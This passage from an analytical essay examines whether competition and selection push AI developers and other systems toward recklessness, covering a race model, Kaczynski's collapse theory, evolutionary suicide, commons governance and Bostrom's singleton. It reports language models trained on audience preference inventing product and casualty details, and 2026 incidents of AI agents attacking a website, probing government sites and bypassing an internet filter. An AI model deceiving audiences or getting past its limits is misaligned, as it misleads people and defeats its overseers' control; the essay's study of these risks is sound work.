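If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, similar reasoning gives a safety level of μ/(ne) for n teams, again with a maximum of 1. When μ and e are both 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. More teams and more enmity make the race more dangerous, while a larger μ makes it safer because skill then matters more than haste.

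Most surprisingly, information can increase the danger. With two teams, and μ and e still at 1, the average lead is one third. The average chance of disaster is therefore about 67% if both teams know both capabilities, compared with 50% if they know neither. A team that knows it is just behind has a strong reason to cut its safety a little further.

These percentages depend entirely on the model's assumptions. In the model, there is only one race, the winner takes everything, and any added safety slows a team down. The teams cannot make binding agreements, and no regulators or customers punish carelessness. If customers preferred safer systems, safety could help a team win. The model also contains no selection, since each team responds to its rivals. The model is therefore a reason to worry about competition even if natural selection never acts on AI companies.

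### Language models that learned to win over an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether training language models to succeed in a market makes them less honest. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for electronic goods, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news articles. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played an audience of 20 characters with different biographies. Each character compared two messages about the same product, candidate or article, explained its opinion, and chose one.

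In one method, the researchers trained the model on the message that most of the audience preferred and discarded the other. In a second, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. They then tested the models on products, candidates and articles not used in training.

After text feedback, the models won between 50.5% and 57.5% of contests against their untrained versions, where 50% would be a tie. The table shows the percentage of messages in which GPT-4o, a larger model, found each problem.

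| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Populism in campaign statements | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |
| Encouragement of harmful behaviour in posts | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |

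The models had instructions to stay truthful, but they sometimes invented details. One pitch described a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. One post about a bombing reported 80 deaths, when the article said at least 78.

Some of the published increases sound larger than they are. El and Zou report 188.6% more disinformation on social media, but this is Qwen's rise from 1.66% to 4.79%, and Llama's rate on the same task fell by more than a quarter. Their summary pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. With the method that produced the 6.3% gain, deceptive marketing rose by 5.7%.

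Deception probably explains little of the success in sales. After text feedback, Llama won 55.9% of its contests, but its share of misleading pitches rose by only 0.32 percentage points. Unless GPT-4o missed many misleading pitches, most of the gain must have come from something else, such as livelier writing. The extra misleading pitches may be a side effect of selecting for persuasive messages, like the fall in accuracy in the market that charged agents for every token. Training a model on randomly chosen messages would help show how much of the change came from the audience's preferences.

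The main reason for caution is that the customers are simulated. They never receive the watch case, so they cannot find out that it is not silicone, return it or warn anyone else. A false claim can therefore help make a sale without any risk of losing one later. All 20 characters also came from one model, so their tastes may reflect that model's biases.

El and Zou also tested Llama's sales pitches on people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). This is good evidence that its persuasiveness extended beyond the simulation. But these people were choosing between descriptions and did not have to use the product either.

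Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?*, a blog post, links the experiment to Alexander's essay and says the same evolutionary forces apply to AI agents. The experiment does not test this, because no honest company lost its business to a dishonest one. It shows that a company can make its model less honest without meaning to. Whether such companies would drive out honest competitors depends on what happens when their customers find out.

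### Why flying and nuclear power became safer

Competition can reward safety. Boudry and Friederich point out that flying became much safer while airlines and manufacturers competed for customers. Passengers want safe flights, and a crash can ruin an airline's reputation and cost it a great deal of money. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. National and international rules also raised standards, as did better engineering.

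Their other example is nuclear power. Reactors became safer over the decades, although early critics predicted that companies competing to build cheap ones would gradually neglect safety. Nuclear power now causes very few deaths for the energy it produces, even counting accidents. Some analysts think the safety rules have become too strict and have slowed the replacement of fossil fuels.

Aviation is the better of the two examples, because many nuclear plants have belonged to state companies or to utilities with a local monopoly. But even in aviation, competition has sometimes worked against safety, as when it encouraged Boeing to take shortcuts with the 737 MAX. Two crashes of the aircraft killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, and regulators, acting from outside the market, had to ground it, in the United States for 20 months. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*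 (2020), a report by a committee of the US House of Representatives, found that Boeing had been under great financial pressure to compete with a new Airbus model.

Boudry and Friederich give two reasons why AI may be harder to regulate than nuclear power or aircraft. The first is that AI has so many uses. Nuclear regulators can concentrate on known dangers, such as a reactor losing its coolant, and can control access to uranium enrichment equipment. AI could cause harm through biological weapons, concentrated political power or systems that seize computers, or in ways nobody has thought of. The second reason is that engineers understand reactors and aircraft much better than they understand AI models.

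They do not think either difference would make AI systems selfish. A system with many uses has to satisfy many different customers and regulators, all of whom select for what they want. But their argument is about selfishness, and competition could also make AI more dangerous by rewarding carelessness. Firms have less commercial reason to be careful when the people they harm are not their customers. An airline that kills its passengers loses business, but if an AI system helps its owner at a stranger's expense, the stranger has no business to take away and may have to rely on courts or regulators.

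### What AI companies did in 2026

The conduct of AI companies in 2026 is some of the best evidence of how much choice they have. In February, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will manage the risks of more powerful models, and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In the race model, too, a team's safety depends on the size of its lead.

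Transformer titled its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses*, which proved premature. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

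OpenAI went further in September, after an agent got past a filter that limited its internet access. The company said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

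These decisions count against the claim that competition leaves companies no choice. OpenAI gave up a product while its rivals carried on, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 that same month. OpenAI did not seem close to failing, either. At the end of September it was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March, according to Reuters's *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports* (2026).

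But the pauses are weaker evidence that a company will restrain itself at its own expense. OpenAI had lost control of its own agents, and even a company that cared only about profit might have stopped to fix that, because an agent that ignores its limits is a bad product and a legal risk. The August pauses were also short. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two days after placing the model in its highest category of cyber risk, though it restricted access to the model's full hacking abilities.

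The public pledges fit the fish farm story better. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, the one step it could take alone, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it. Three days later, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down, although he said Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

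OpenAI had already called for mandatory national rules on 9 September, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). A company that wants to be careful but fears its rivals would ask for such rules, just as an honest fish farmer would want a law requiring filters. So would a large company that expected the rules to burden smaller competitors more.

Governments are under similar pressure. President Trump said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue* (2026), though the United States and China did agree on a channel for dealing with AI incidents. On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which the Associated Press described in *Trump says top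 tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, so it resembles a promise by the fish farmers to run their filters that no one enforces with fines.

OpenAI's September pause is a harder test than the one in August because it has no fixed end. The company said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). If OpenAI sticks to this condition while competitors overtake it and customers leave, the claim that competition leaves nobody able to hold back will look much weaker. If it resumes early because rivals are getting ahead, that will be better evidence for Alexander's argument than anything the companies did in August.

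## Kaczynski's argument that competition must end in collapse

Alexander and Critch think people could escape destructive competition if they found a way to coordinate. Ted Kaczynski, who killed three people and wounded 23 with mail bombs between 1978 and 1995, thought no such way existed. In his 2011 essay, he set out seven propositions about self-propagating systems, his term for anything that tends to promote its own survival and spread. He concluded that competition among the largest of them will wreck the planet.

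He later expanded the essay into a chapter of *Anti-Tech Revolution* (2020), where he is more open about its weak points. He writes that he is going "out on a limb" in both his assumptions and his inferences, and accepts that rational people may disagree with him.

### From forest kingdoms to global powers

Kaczynski's first proposition is that self-propagating systems will arise in any rich enough environment, and that natural selection will give them increasingly complex and subtle ways of surviving. In the book, he adds that selection can give human groups ways of surviving as subtle as the eye and the immune system. This claim is too strong because nations and corporations rarely leave many copies of themselves, though people may design equally subtle survival methods for them.

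The argument depends mostly on the second proposition, that in the short term selection favours systems that pursue their immediate advantage with little regard for the future. Kaczynski imagines a forest divided among small rival kingdoms. A kingdom that clears more trees can grow more food, which supports more people and a larger army. Any kingdom that spares its trees loses to its neighbours, so the reckless kingdoms take over the region. Eventually the loss of the forest ruins the land, and they all collapse.

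The outcome depends partly on how soon cleared land fails. Suppose reckless and restrained kingdoms each start with half the land, and the ratio of reckless to restrained land grows by 2% a year. The reckless kingdoms hold 73% of the land after 50 years and 98% after 200. If cleared land fails after 50 years, the restrained kingdoms still have more than a quarter of the region and can expand as their rivals starve. If it fails after 200 years, almost nobody is left to take over. The outcome also depends on who suffers the damage. If clearing trees ruins only the kingdom that does it, the reckless kingdoms eventually die out, but if it silts up a river that everyone uses, the restrained kingdoms suffer too.

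Kaczynski gives few real examples. He thinks something similar probably happened among the ancient Maya, but concedes that competition was unlikely to be the only cause of their collapse and that "clean" historical examples are hard to find. In the essay, he invented a story about two savings banks because he did not know enough economics to cite a real case. In the book, he uses the financial crisis that began in 2007. Fannie Mae, a huge mortgage company with government backing, feared that it would lose business if it refused to deal in risky home loans. It started dealing in them, and the government had to rescue it when house prices fell. This is good evidence that competition can push firms into risks that later ruin them, although many banks survived.

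The third proposition is that systems come to depend on the larger system around them. Resources spent preparing for its collapse are wasted as long as it holds together, so selection works against systems that prepare. Domestic sheep would soon die without farmers, and whales drown if they stay underwater too long because their ancestors lost their gills. Kaczynski also points out that Britain had grown so dependent on imported food by the world wars that German submarines might have starved it into surrender. But Britain was still able to adapt to the sudden threat with convoys, rationing and more home-grown food.

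The next three propositions concern distance. A system can operate only where it can get news and send help quickly, so transport and communication limit how far it can spread. Kaczynski thinks this is the only consistent limit on how far human groups spread, and that some of them will always grow to roughly the size it allows. The Romans used roads and shipping to hold a large empire together, and the Incas used relays of runners. Now that people can travel and send messages almost anywhere, he expects some groups to operate across the whole world.

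Kaczynski claims only that selection produces some groups with global reach, and corporations, religions and criminal networks did become global. The British Empire fits this part of the argument less well. It covered about a quarter of the world's land in 1920 and had mostly broken up by 1970, even though aircraft and telephones were making distant places easier to govern.

His last proposition is that when distance hardly matters, power becomes concentrated in a few global systems, because the strongest eliminate or subdue the others. If small systems formed a coalition strong enough to resist, the coalition would itself be a global system. Since 1945, conquest has rarely eliminated weak states, but two countries still hold nearly 90% of the world's nuclear weapons.

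Catastrophe does not appear in any of these propositions. Kaczynski adds it by saying that "intuition tells us" desperate competition among a few global powers will tear the world apart. He then tries to make this more precise by arguing that all complex organisms and organisations developed while conditions on Earth stayed within certain limits, and that they depend on those limits. A few powers with modern technology and no concern for the future would, he argues, push conditions far outside them. He finds it extremely difficult to imagine any other outcome, but his difficulty is not evidence that no other outcome is possible.

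### Tightly linked systems

Kaczynski's second argument for the same conclusion comes from the study of industrial accidents. A system is most likely to break down catastrophically if it is both complex and tightly linked. Complexity makes the effects of small disturbances unpredictable, and tight links let a failure in one part spread quickly to the others. He thinks the world has been complex for a long time, but that fast transport and communication have only recently linked it tightly enough for a local breakdown to reach everyone.

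The idea comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, whose *Normal Accidents* (1984) began with the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Perrow argued that such plants will have serious accidents sooner or later, however careful their operators are. But a breakdown that is bound to happen need not destroy everything connected to it. No one died in the accident at Three Mile Island, and the electricity grid around the plant kept running.

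Links can also help countries survive a crisis. A country whose harvest fails can buy grain abroad, while an isolated one may starve. *Contagion in Financial Networks* (Gai and Kapadia, 2010) models this trade-off among banks that lend to one another, where one bank's failure causes losses for its lenders. More links can make widespread failure less likely, because each lender bears a smaller share of the loss. But when failures do spread, they can reach almost the whole network. This supports Kaczynski's claim that breakdowns in a linked world can be very large, but not his claim that linking makes them inevitable.

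In the book, he considers "decoupling", putting barriers between the parts of a system so that a failure in one cannot reach the rest. He accepts that this might work in a chemical factory or a banking system. For the whole world, he thinks it would take an elaborate plan regulating every country's political and economic development, which nobody could carry out. But people can add incomplete barriers one at a time, without a plan for the world. The New York Stock Exchange introduced automatic trading halts after the crash of 1987, and governments can close their borders during an epidemic.

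### Why he thinks a united world would also fail

One power might defeat all its rivals, or the leading powers might agree to stop competing dangerously. Either could produce what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. Kaczynski thinks this is unlikely, since the leading powers have not managed to abolish war or nuclear weapons. He also gives three reasons why the peace would not last even if it did happen.

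The first is that the world would still be complex and tightly linked. The second is that the parts of a large system cooperate mainly because they face a common enemy, and would turn on each other without one. In the book, he supports this with four cases: Rome after its major wars ended in about 130 BC, Mexico after it defeated a Spanish landing in about 1829, the United States after independence, and the quarrels between British and American commanders once Germany was clearly losing the Second World War.

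In two of these cases, the parties settled their quarrels. The American states put up tariffs against each other after 1783, but within a few years they adopted a constitution that bound them more closely. Britain and the United States finished the Second World War together and remained allies. The American Civil War, which began in 1861, fits Kaczynski's prediction better.

Japan is a stronger counterexample. After more than a century of civil war, the Tokugawa shoguns united the country in the early 1600s. Japan faced little foreign threat for most of the next 250 years, yet its lords did not go back to fighting each other. In *The Green Archipelago* (1989), the historian Conrad Totman describes how a building boom early in this period stripped much of the country's accessible forest, and how rulers and villages then restricted logging and planted trees. Japan damaged its forests as the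 forest kingdoms did, but it responded with restraint and did not collapse.

The third reason is that new self-propagating systems would keep arising inside the united world and evolving ways to escape notice or control. Kaczynski mentions drug cartels and hackers, but considers legal organisations such as new corporations more important. He also mentions armies that come to dominate the governments they serve. Such challengers certainly appear, but his argument works only if some of them grow strong enough to restart global competition, and most criminal gangs and new companies never come close to that.

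Kaczynski considers the objection that the world could be organised as well as a mammal's body, whose enormous number of cells descend from cells able to live alone but rarely compete destructively unless the animal gets cancer. He replies that mammals owe this harmony to hundreds of millions of years of selection. Their ancestors had to pass tests lasting anywhere from one generation to millions, and each generation usually had millions of individuals. He says global powers will number only in the dozens or perhaps the hundreds, and that a few failures would do so much damage that nothing would be left to select.

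In an appendix to *Anti-Tech Revolution*, Kaczynski argues that government agencies are less efficient than private firms because selection among countries is weak. There are only about 200 countries, and they are seldom replaced. This weakens his case that competition must end in collapse, because if selection is too weak to make governments efficient, it may also be too weak to remove the cautious ones. He could answer that safeguards are complicated and take many steps to evolve, while recklessness takes only one. That would explain why reckless powers often appear, but it would not show that all the leading powers must be reckless. With so few of them, the outcome depends heavily on chance and on what particular governments decide.

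In his reply, he also assumes that only selection can build safeguards, but people design them too. He argues in the first chapter of the book that nobody can steer a society rationally because complex societies are too hard to predict. That is a good reason to doubt grand plans, but people can still notice and repair failures in a society they cannot predict.

### Intelligent machines and the Fermi paradox

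Kaczynski intends the argument to apply to anything that competes, so it does not depend on human greed or folly. He expects that if machines replaced people, they too would form global systems, split into factions and ruin the conditions they depend on.

In the book, he also argues that people would not last long alongside such machines even if the collapse never came. Governments and corporations now look after many people who contribute nothing to them. He thinks they do so because they still need everyone else, and the useful majority would resent a system that discarded them when they grew old. If machines did all the work, this reason would disappear, and selection would favour systems that got rid of people, perhaps in stages to reduce the risk of rebellion. The machines would only need to make better technical decisions than people do, not understand art or hold a conversation.

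Kaczynski does not think people could save themselves by merging with machines. He argues that any biological part would last only until someone made a cheaper artificial one, and that feelings such as love and compassion would disappear first if they interfered with the work. This part of his argument resembles Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual disempowerment. It could be right even if his argument for collapse is wrong, since an economy can exclude people without destroying itself.

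Kaczynski also uses his theory to explain the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations even though there should apparently be many. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had objected that many civilisations could not all have destroyed themselves. Kaczynski answers that they could have, if every advanced civilisation goes through the same destructive process.

The silence fits his theory, but it also fits the possibility that other civilisations never existed. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord found a substantial chance that humans are alone in the observable universe when they fully accounted for how little scientists know about the origin of life and intelligence. Kaczynski himself calls one estimate of billions of civilisations "wildly overoptimistic", and if there were fewer to begin with, his theory has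 less silence to explain.

### Hanson's and Moen's objections

The economist Robin Hanson reviewed the book in *Kaczynski's Collapse Theory*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He mainly objects to the claim that competitors cannot spare the resources to prepare for rare disasters. He says most of the large competing systems we know of spend a lot on such preparation. He gives no examples, but they are easy to find. Members of the International Energy Agency, for instance, must hold enough oil to replace at least 90 days of net imports. A shared rule like this helps competitors afford the cost, since their rivals must pay it too. In Dutta and Radner's model, firms with large reserves outlast those that pay out everything they can.

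Hanson also points out that disasters have been able to spread around the world for centuries, yet the world economy has never fallen by half. He estimates that a total collapse would take at least thirty halvings. That would shrink the world economy by a factor of about a billion, to an annual output of roughly $100,000. In 2020, the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, world output fell by about 3%.

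This record is good evidence against the idea that a linked world is always close to breaking down. It is weaker evidence about new dangers such as nuclear weapons, which have existed only since 1945. The record also could not include a total collapse, because nobody would be left keeping economic statistics, and steady growth can continue until just before a collapse.

The third objection is that Kaczynski's claim should be easy to test in small systems of competitors, but Hanson knows of no tests that support it. *Local Migration Promotes Competitive Restraint in a Host–Pathogen 'Tragedy of the Commons'* (2006) describes an experiment that comes close. Benjamin Kerr and colleagues grew bacteria and a virus that kills them in hundreds of small wells, and moved samples between wells. Some viruses were "rapacious", beating milder ones in the same well but producing fewer viruses when they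 had a well to themselves. The milder viruses came to dominate when samples moved only between neighbouring wells, but the rapacious ones did when samples could move anywhere.

The virus experiment supports Kaczynski's view that long-distance links favour recklessness, but it does not show that everything must die as a result. It also supports Hanson's suggestion that anyone who believed the theory should prefer dividing the world into a dozen mostly isolated regions to destroying civilisation. Kaczynski could answer that countries that trade would outcompete those that do not.

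In *The Unabomber's Ethics* (2019), the philosopher Ole Martin Moen criticises Kaczynski's call for a revolution to destroy industrial society before it could do more harm. Moen argues that this call depends on listing the harms of technology while giving almost no weight to its benefits, even though life expectancy has more than doubled since the late eighteenth century. Kaczynski thought people without modern medicine could accept disease stoically, but he did not expect people today to be equally stoic about office work or pollution.

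Moen adds that the revolution would have to succeed in every country, because any country that kept its technology would gain an advantage. So Kaczynski's own theory of competition predicts that his remedy would fail.

### Populations that evolve towards extinction

Biologists have a more exact version of the idea that competition can destroy the competitors, which they call evolutionary suicide. *Necessary and sufficient conditions for evolutionary suicide* (Gyllenberg and Parvinen, 2001) uses the term for cases where a population that could have survived evolves traits that make its survival impossible. This can happen because selection favours traits that help individuals do better than their rivals, even if those traits make life worse for all of them once they are common.

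Vitale and Kisdi (2018) recall an early example by Hiroyuki Matsuda and Peter Abrams, in which a fixed number of predators hunt a prey population. Prey that spend less time looking for food are less likely to be eaten, so selection favours timid animals. But timid animals eat less and have fewer young, so the population shrinks. The predators can catch only a limited number of animals a day, so a large population gives each animal some protection. As the population shrinks, each survivor is in more danger, and selection favours still more timidity. Eventually the population can no longer replace its losses and crashes.

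In the models that Gyllenberg and Parvinen consider, evolutionary suicide requires an abrupt loss of viability, in which the population falls from a fairly high level to zero. If the population instead shrank gradually to zero as the trait changed, selection would stop before extinction.

Invented numbers can illustrate the reason. In the gradual case, suppose a harmful trait has reduced a population to a few individuals, each leaving an average of 1.001 surviving offspring. A mutant with slightly more of the trait would leave only 0.999, because it has few others to exploit. Its line would die out, and the trait would go no further.

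In the abrupt case, suppose 1,000 animals protect each other and each leaves one surviving offspring on average. A mutant that contributes less to the common defence leaves 1.02, because the other 999 still protect it. The trait spreads while the population is large and apparently healthy. Eventually the defence becomes too weak to work, and every animal leaves only 0.7. Gyllenberg describes the population as following a stable path until it reaches the end of that path and suddenly drops to extinction.

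In *Evolutionary Suicide through a Non-Catastrophic Bifurcation*, Barbara Boldin and Éva Kisdi (2016) found exceptions, diseases that can drive themselves extinct gradually. In their models, each host keeps meeting the same number of others however few are left, as may happen with a sexually transmitted infection, so the disease spreads just as easily among the survivors and gains nothing from restraint as its hosts become rare. According to *Adaptive Dynamics and Evolving Biodiversity*, even evolution that gradually makes a population more viable can end in a sudden collapse.

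The theory therefore supports Kaczynski's claim that competitors can destroy themselves without anyone making a mistake, and helps to show when this is likely. If a resource runs out slowly, the powers that depend on it most weaken first, and recklessness stops being an advantage. The danger is greatest when recklessness remains an advantage until the collapse. A nuclear arms race could be like that, because each new weapon may seem to make its owner safer until war breaks out.

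The climate may also have such an edge. *Parallels and promising directions* (2018) reports an estimate by the geophysicist Daniel Rothman that humans are on course to produce roughly enough carbon by about 2100 to trigger a mass extinction. Rothman thought such an extinction could take thousands of years to unfold.

### Bacteria that cheat

Laboratory populations sometimes destroy themselves. The soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* survives starvation by cooperating. Tens of thousands of cells gather into a mound, where a small minority become tough spores and many of the rest die. *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms* describes mutants that make few spores on their own but more than their share when mixed with cooperative cells. These cheats can spread quickly, and some cause the whole population to crash.

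In *Competitive Fates of Bacterial Social Parasites* (2003), Francesca Fiegna and Gregory Velicer mixed each of several kinds of cheat with normal cells and put the mixtures through repeated cycles of starvation and regrowth. Some cheats became common without doing much harm to the population. Others survived a severe population crash. In some mixtures, the cheats died out and the normal cells recovered, and in others the whole population went extinct.

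All the mixtures contained cheats and cooperators in the same kind of environment, but they had four different outcomes. Kaczynski's theory predicts only the last. The experiments were also short, which left little time for defences to evolve. *The Limits of Our Explanation* describes another experiment in which continued cheating caused a cooperative strain to evolve that could suppress the cheats, probably by producing a substance that inhibits them.

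Conflict between strains may be closer than cheating to what Kaczynski had in mind. Fiegna and Velicer (2005), in *Exploitative and Hierarchical Antagonism in a Cooperative Bacterium*, took nine strains from distant places, all able to cooperate, and starved them together in every possible pair. Most of the pairs harmed each other and produced fewer spores in total, and some died out completely. The strains had not lived together before the experiment, so it resembles a sudden first encounter more than a long rivalry.

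Distance can also protect cooperators. Some cheats exploit only the strain they came from, and *Allopatric divergence of cooperators confers cheating resistance* reports that cooperators with a separate evolutionary history can resist them. A cheat that ruins one population may therefore do little harm to another if the two have had time to diverge.

### Commons that people managed

The forest kingdoms closely resemble a problem in economics. In *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), the ecologist Garrett Hardin imagined herders who keep adding cows to a shared pasture until they ruin it, for the same reason that Alexander's fish farmers switch off their filters. *Using mathematical modeling to ask meaningful biological questions* (2018) treats such cases as evolutionary suicide when the users cannot survive without the resource, and considers what kind of intervention might prevent it.

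In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom described communities that had shared pastures, forests or irrigation water for centuries without ruining them. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the shared summer pasture than they could feed over the winter. Farmers around Valencia in Spain have long taken turns to draw water from shared canals, and a court of elected farmers settles their disputes.

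In all these arrangements, it was clear who could use the resource, and the users helped to make the rules. They watched each other or hired someone to do it. A first offence usually brought only a small penalty, and repeated offences brought larger ones. In the forest kingdoms, a kingdom that cuts too many trees suffers for it only years later, when the forest is gone. In Törbel, a herder who cheated had to pay a fine that year, so restraint no longer put honest herders at a disadvantage.

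Ostrom chose her successful cases partly because they had lasted, so they cannot be used to estimate how often commons survive. She also described failures, including Turkish fisheries where too many boats competed for the same fish. But Kaczynski claims that restraint always loses in the end, and a few clear exceptions that last for centuries are enough to refute that.

Kaczynski could fairly reply that Törbel did not have to fear conquest by another village. In *Revisiting the Commons* (1999), Ostrom and four colleagues discussed the difficulty of working on a larger scale. Global agreements involve far more people, who have less in common, and a country that dislikes the rules can usually refuse to join. They also pointed out that people have only one globe to experiment with. This is very close to Kaczynski's argument that global powers will not get enough trials to learn from their errors,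 but Ostrom and her colleagues concluded that people should maintain many different local institutions and learn from those.

Countries have shown some restraint on a global scale too. In the book, Kaczynski calls the treaty against chemicals that damage the ozone layer "a clear success". He says it was possible only because those chemicals had little economic importance and industry could replace them, whereas every industrial country depends on fossil fuels. By his own account, then, good enough substitutes make restraint possible. Solar power has since become one of the cheapest sources of new electricity in much of the world, so an agreement on carbon may become easier than he expected.

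He also complains that no one has banned nuclear weapons. Since 2021 a United Nations treaty has banned them for the countries that joined it, but no nuclear-armed state has joined. Even so, the number of nuclear weapons has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, and the two leading nuclear rivals made most of those cuts. This is evidence that competitors can hold back. But the two rivals kept more than enough weapons to destroy each other, and their treaty on medium-range missiles collapsed in 2019, so they may not keep holding back.

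### From tendencies to near certainty

Several of the propositions are reasonable as tendencies. Competition often rewards those who ignore the future, organisations come to rely on the conditions around them, and modern communication lets a few of them act everywhere. These are good reasons to expect serious crises, but Kaczynski claims much more. In the book, he treats as nearly certain a disaster about as bad as the one that killed the dinosaurs, leaving very few humans alive, if any. He calls his further prediction, that Earth will lose all complex life, "unproven" and says it is his personal opinion.

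His evidence for this is a long list of environmental harms, including toxic mines, radioactive waste, a warming climate and solar panels that take sunlight from plants. He admits that it is "anybody's guess" whether the known harms would be enough to upset the atmosphere. He then adds future harms that nobody can yet imagine. There may well be some, but he does not make the same allowance for unforeseen remedies.

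The essay also relies heavily on the words "sooner or later." If the risk of collapse stays at 1% a year, a society has less than one chance in 20,000 of lasting 1,000 years. But if the risk starts at 1% and halves every 50 years, as people learn from smaller crises and build better safeguards, the yearly risks add up to a limited total. The society then has about a 48% chance of never collapsing, so the danger is still frightening, but collapse is far from certain.

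To reach near certainty, Kaczynski therefore has to show that the risk cannot keep falling. His second proposition is supposed to show this, because it implies that whoever sacrifices an advantage for safety will lose to someone who does not. But the herders of Törbel and the rulers of Tokugawa Japan made such sacrifices for centuries, and in both places someone could punish those who refused.

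## Whether selection can be stopped or outcompeted

The herders of Törbel could fine a neighbour who overgrazed the pasture because they all answered to the same village, but governments and AI companies have no such common authority. Bostrom concluded that only a single worldwide authority could change the course of competition that is leading to a bad outcome. Other writers think people with good values could compete as hard as everyone else and keep their share. Remmelt Ellen and Forrest Landry, two writers on AI risk, think neither approach would save humans once machines can maintain themselves.

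### A rich world with nobody in it

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, argues that evolution's record of producing minds, language and science is misleading evidence that it will keep producing better things. Even if life had died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it began, anyone able to think about the question would live on one of the remaining planets and would look back on the same long run of success.

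He describes two futures in which evolution continues to produce complex and intelligent things while everything people value disappears. One begins with mind uploading, a hypothetical technique for running a scanned brain as a program. An uploaded person could hire one program to do arithmetic, another to find the right words, and eventually a third to make decisions. Uploads who insisted on doing these things themselves, like people who knit their own cardigans, would be less efficient and would lose ground to uploads who hired out more of their thinking. The economy might end up immensely rich but run by specialised programs, none of them conscious, so "there would be nobody there to benefit from it".

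In the other future, workers are still conscious but do nothing except work. They have given up jokes, love, art and sport because these add nothing to output.

Bostrom argues that evolution may not preserve these tastes, even though it produced them, because the conditions that once rewarded them may not last. People's desires already fit modern conditions badly. For example, hardly any men donate constantly to sperm banks, though doing so would give them many more children. Incomes have risen for two centuries because economies have grown faster than populations, which is possible only because people want few children and take years to raise them. Uploads would need no childhood, and Bostrom thinks their numbers could double in days. If the population doubled every week and the economy every four weeks, income per head would fall to an eighth in four weeks. Copying would slow only when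 most uploads could barely pay for the computers they ran on.

Art and play might survive as ways of showing off, like a peacock's tail. Bostrom doubts it, because people tend to rely less on display when they have better evidence. Lenders already look at bank statements rather than expensive watches, and an auditor who could inspect a mind directly would need display even less.

At first, people who kept their leisure could be outcompeted without anyone dying. They might keep all their property and lose only because their share of a growing world shrank. Bostrom would still call that a disaster, because their competitors would use up resources that could have supported good lives. He also doubts that people could protect their property forever from much more powerful neighbours.

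He does not predict either future, and says there is no strong reason to think that evolution is heading that way or that it isn't. Both futures depend on the drawbacks of consciousness or enjoyment outweighing what it contributes to work, and nobody knows whether they do.

### Why Bostrom thinks only a singleton could prevent it

One way to stop selection would be to prevent ruthless variants from arising. Bostrom accepts that error-checking could almost eliminate accidental changes in copied programs. But minds also change by learning, gaining new abilities or combining with other programs, and preventing all of that would require a society that forbids experimentation. Besides, some people alive today would happily copy themselves and give up leisure to get ahead, and he sees no way to remove them that is both practical and ethical.

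He therefore prefers to change which variants spread. A government could tax outsourced thinking and subsidise conscious minds that enjoy their lives. Businesses would still outsource where it was most productive. He doubts that a free market would protect such minds on its own, partly because even if a million people wanted them to exist in the distant future, each would know that their own contribution would make almost no difference.

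A country that adopted these policies alone would produce less than its rivals. Selection would then act among countries, and the ruthless ones would gain. Countries that foresaw this might drop the policies before losing anything. A singleton, with one decision-making agency at the top, would have no outside competitors, so producing less would not put it at a disadvantage.

This reasoning applies only to restraint that makes a country less competitive, so a country can still ban a dangerous practice alone if the ban barely affects its competitiveness. Bostrom also defines a singleton very broadly. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance, or even a shared moral code that people reliably enforced. His conclusion is therefore less extreme than it sounds, since it requires only some way to enforce limits on competition worldwide.

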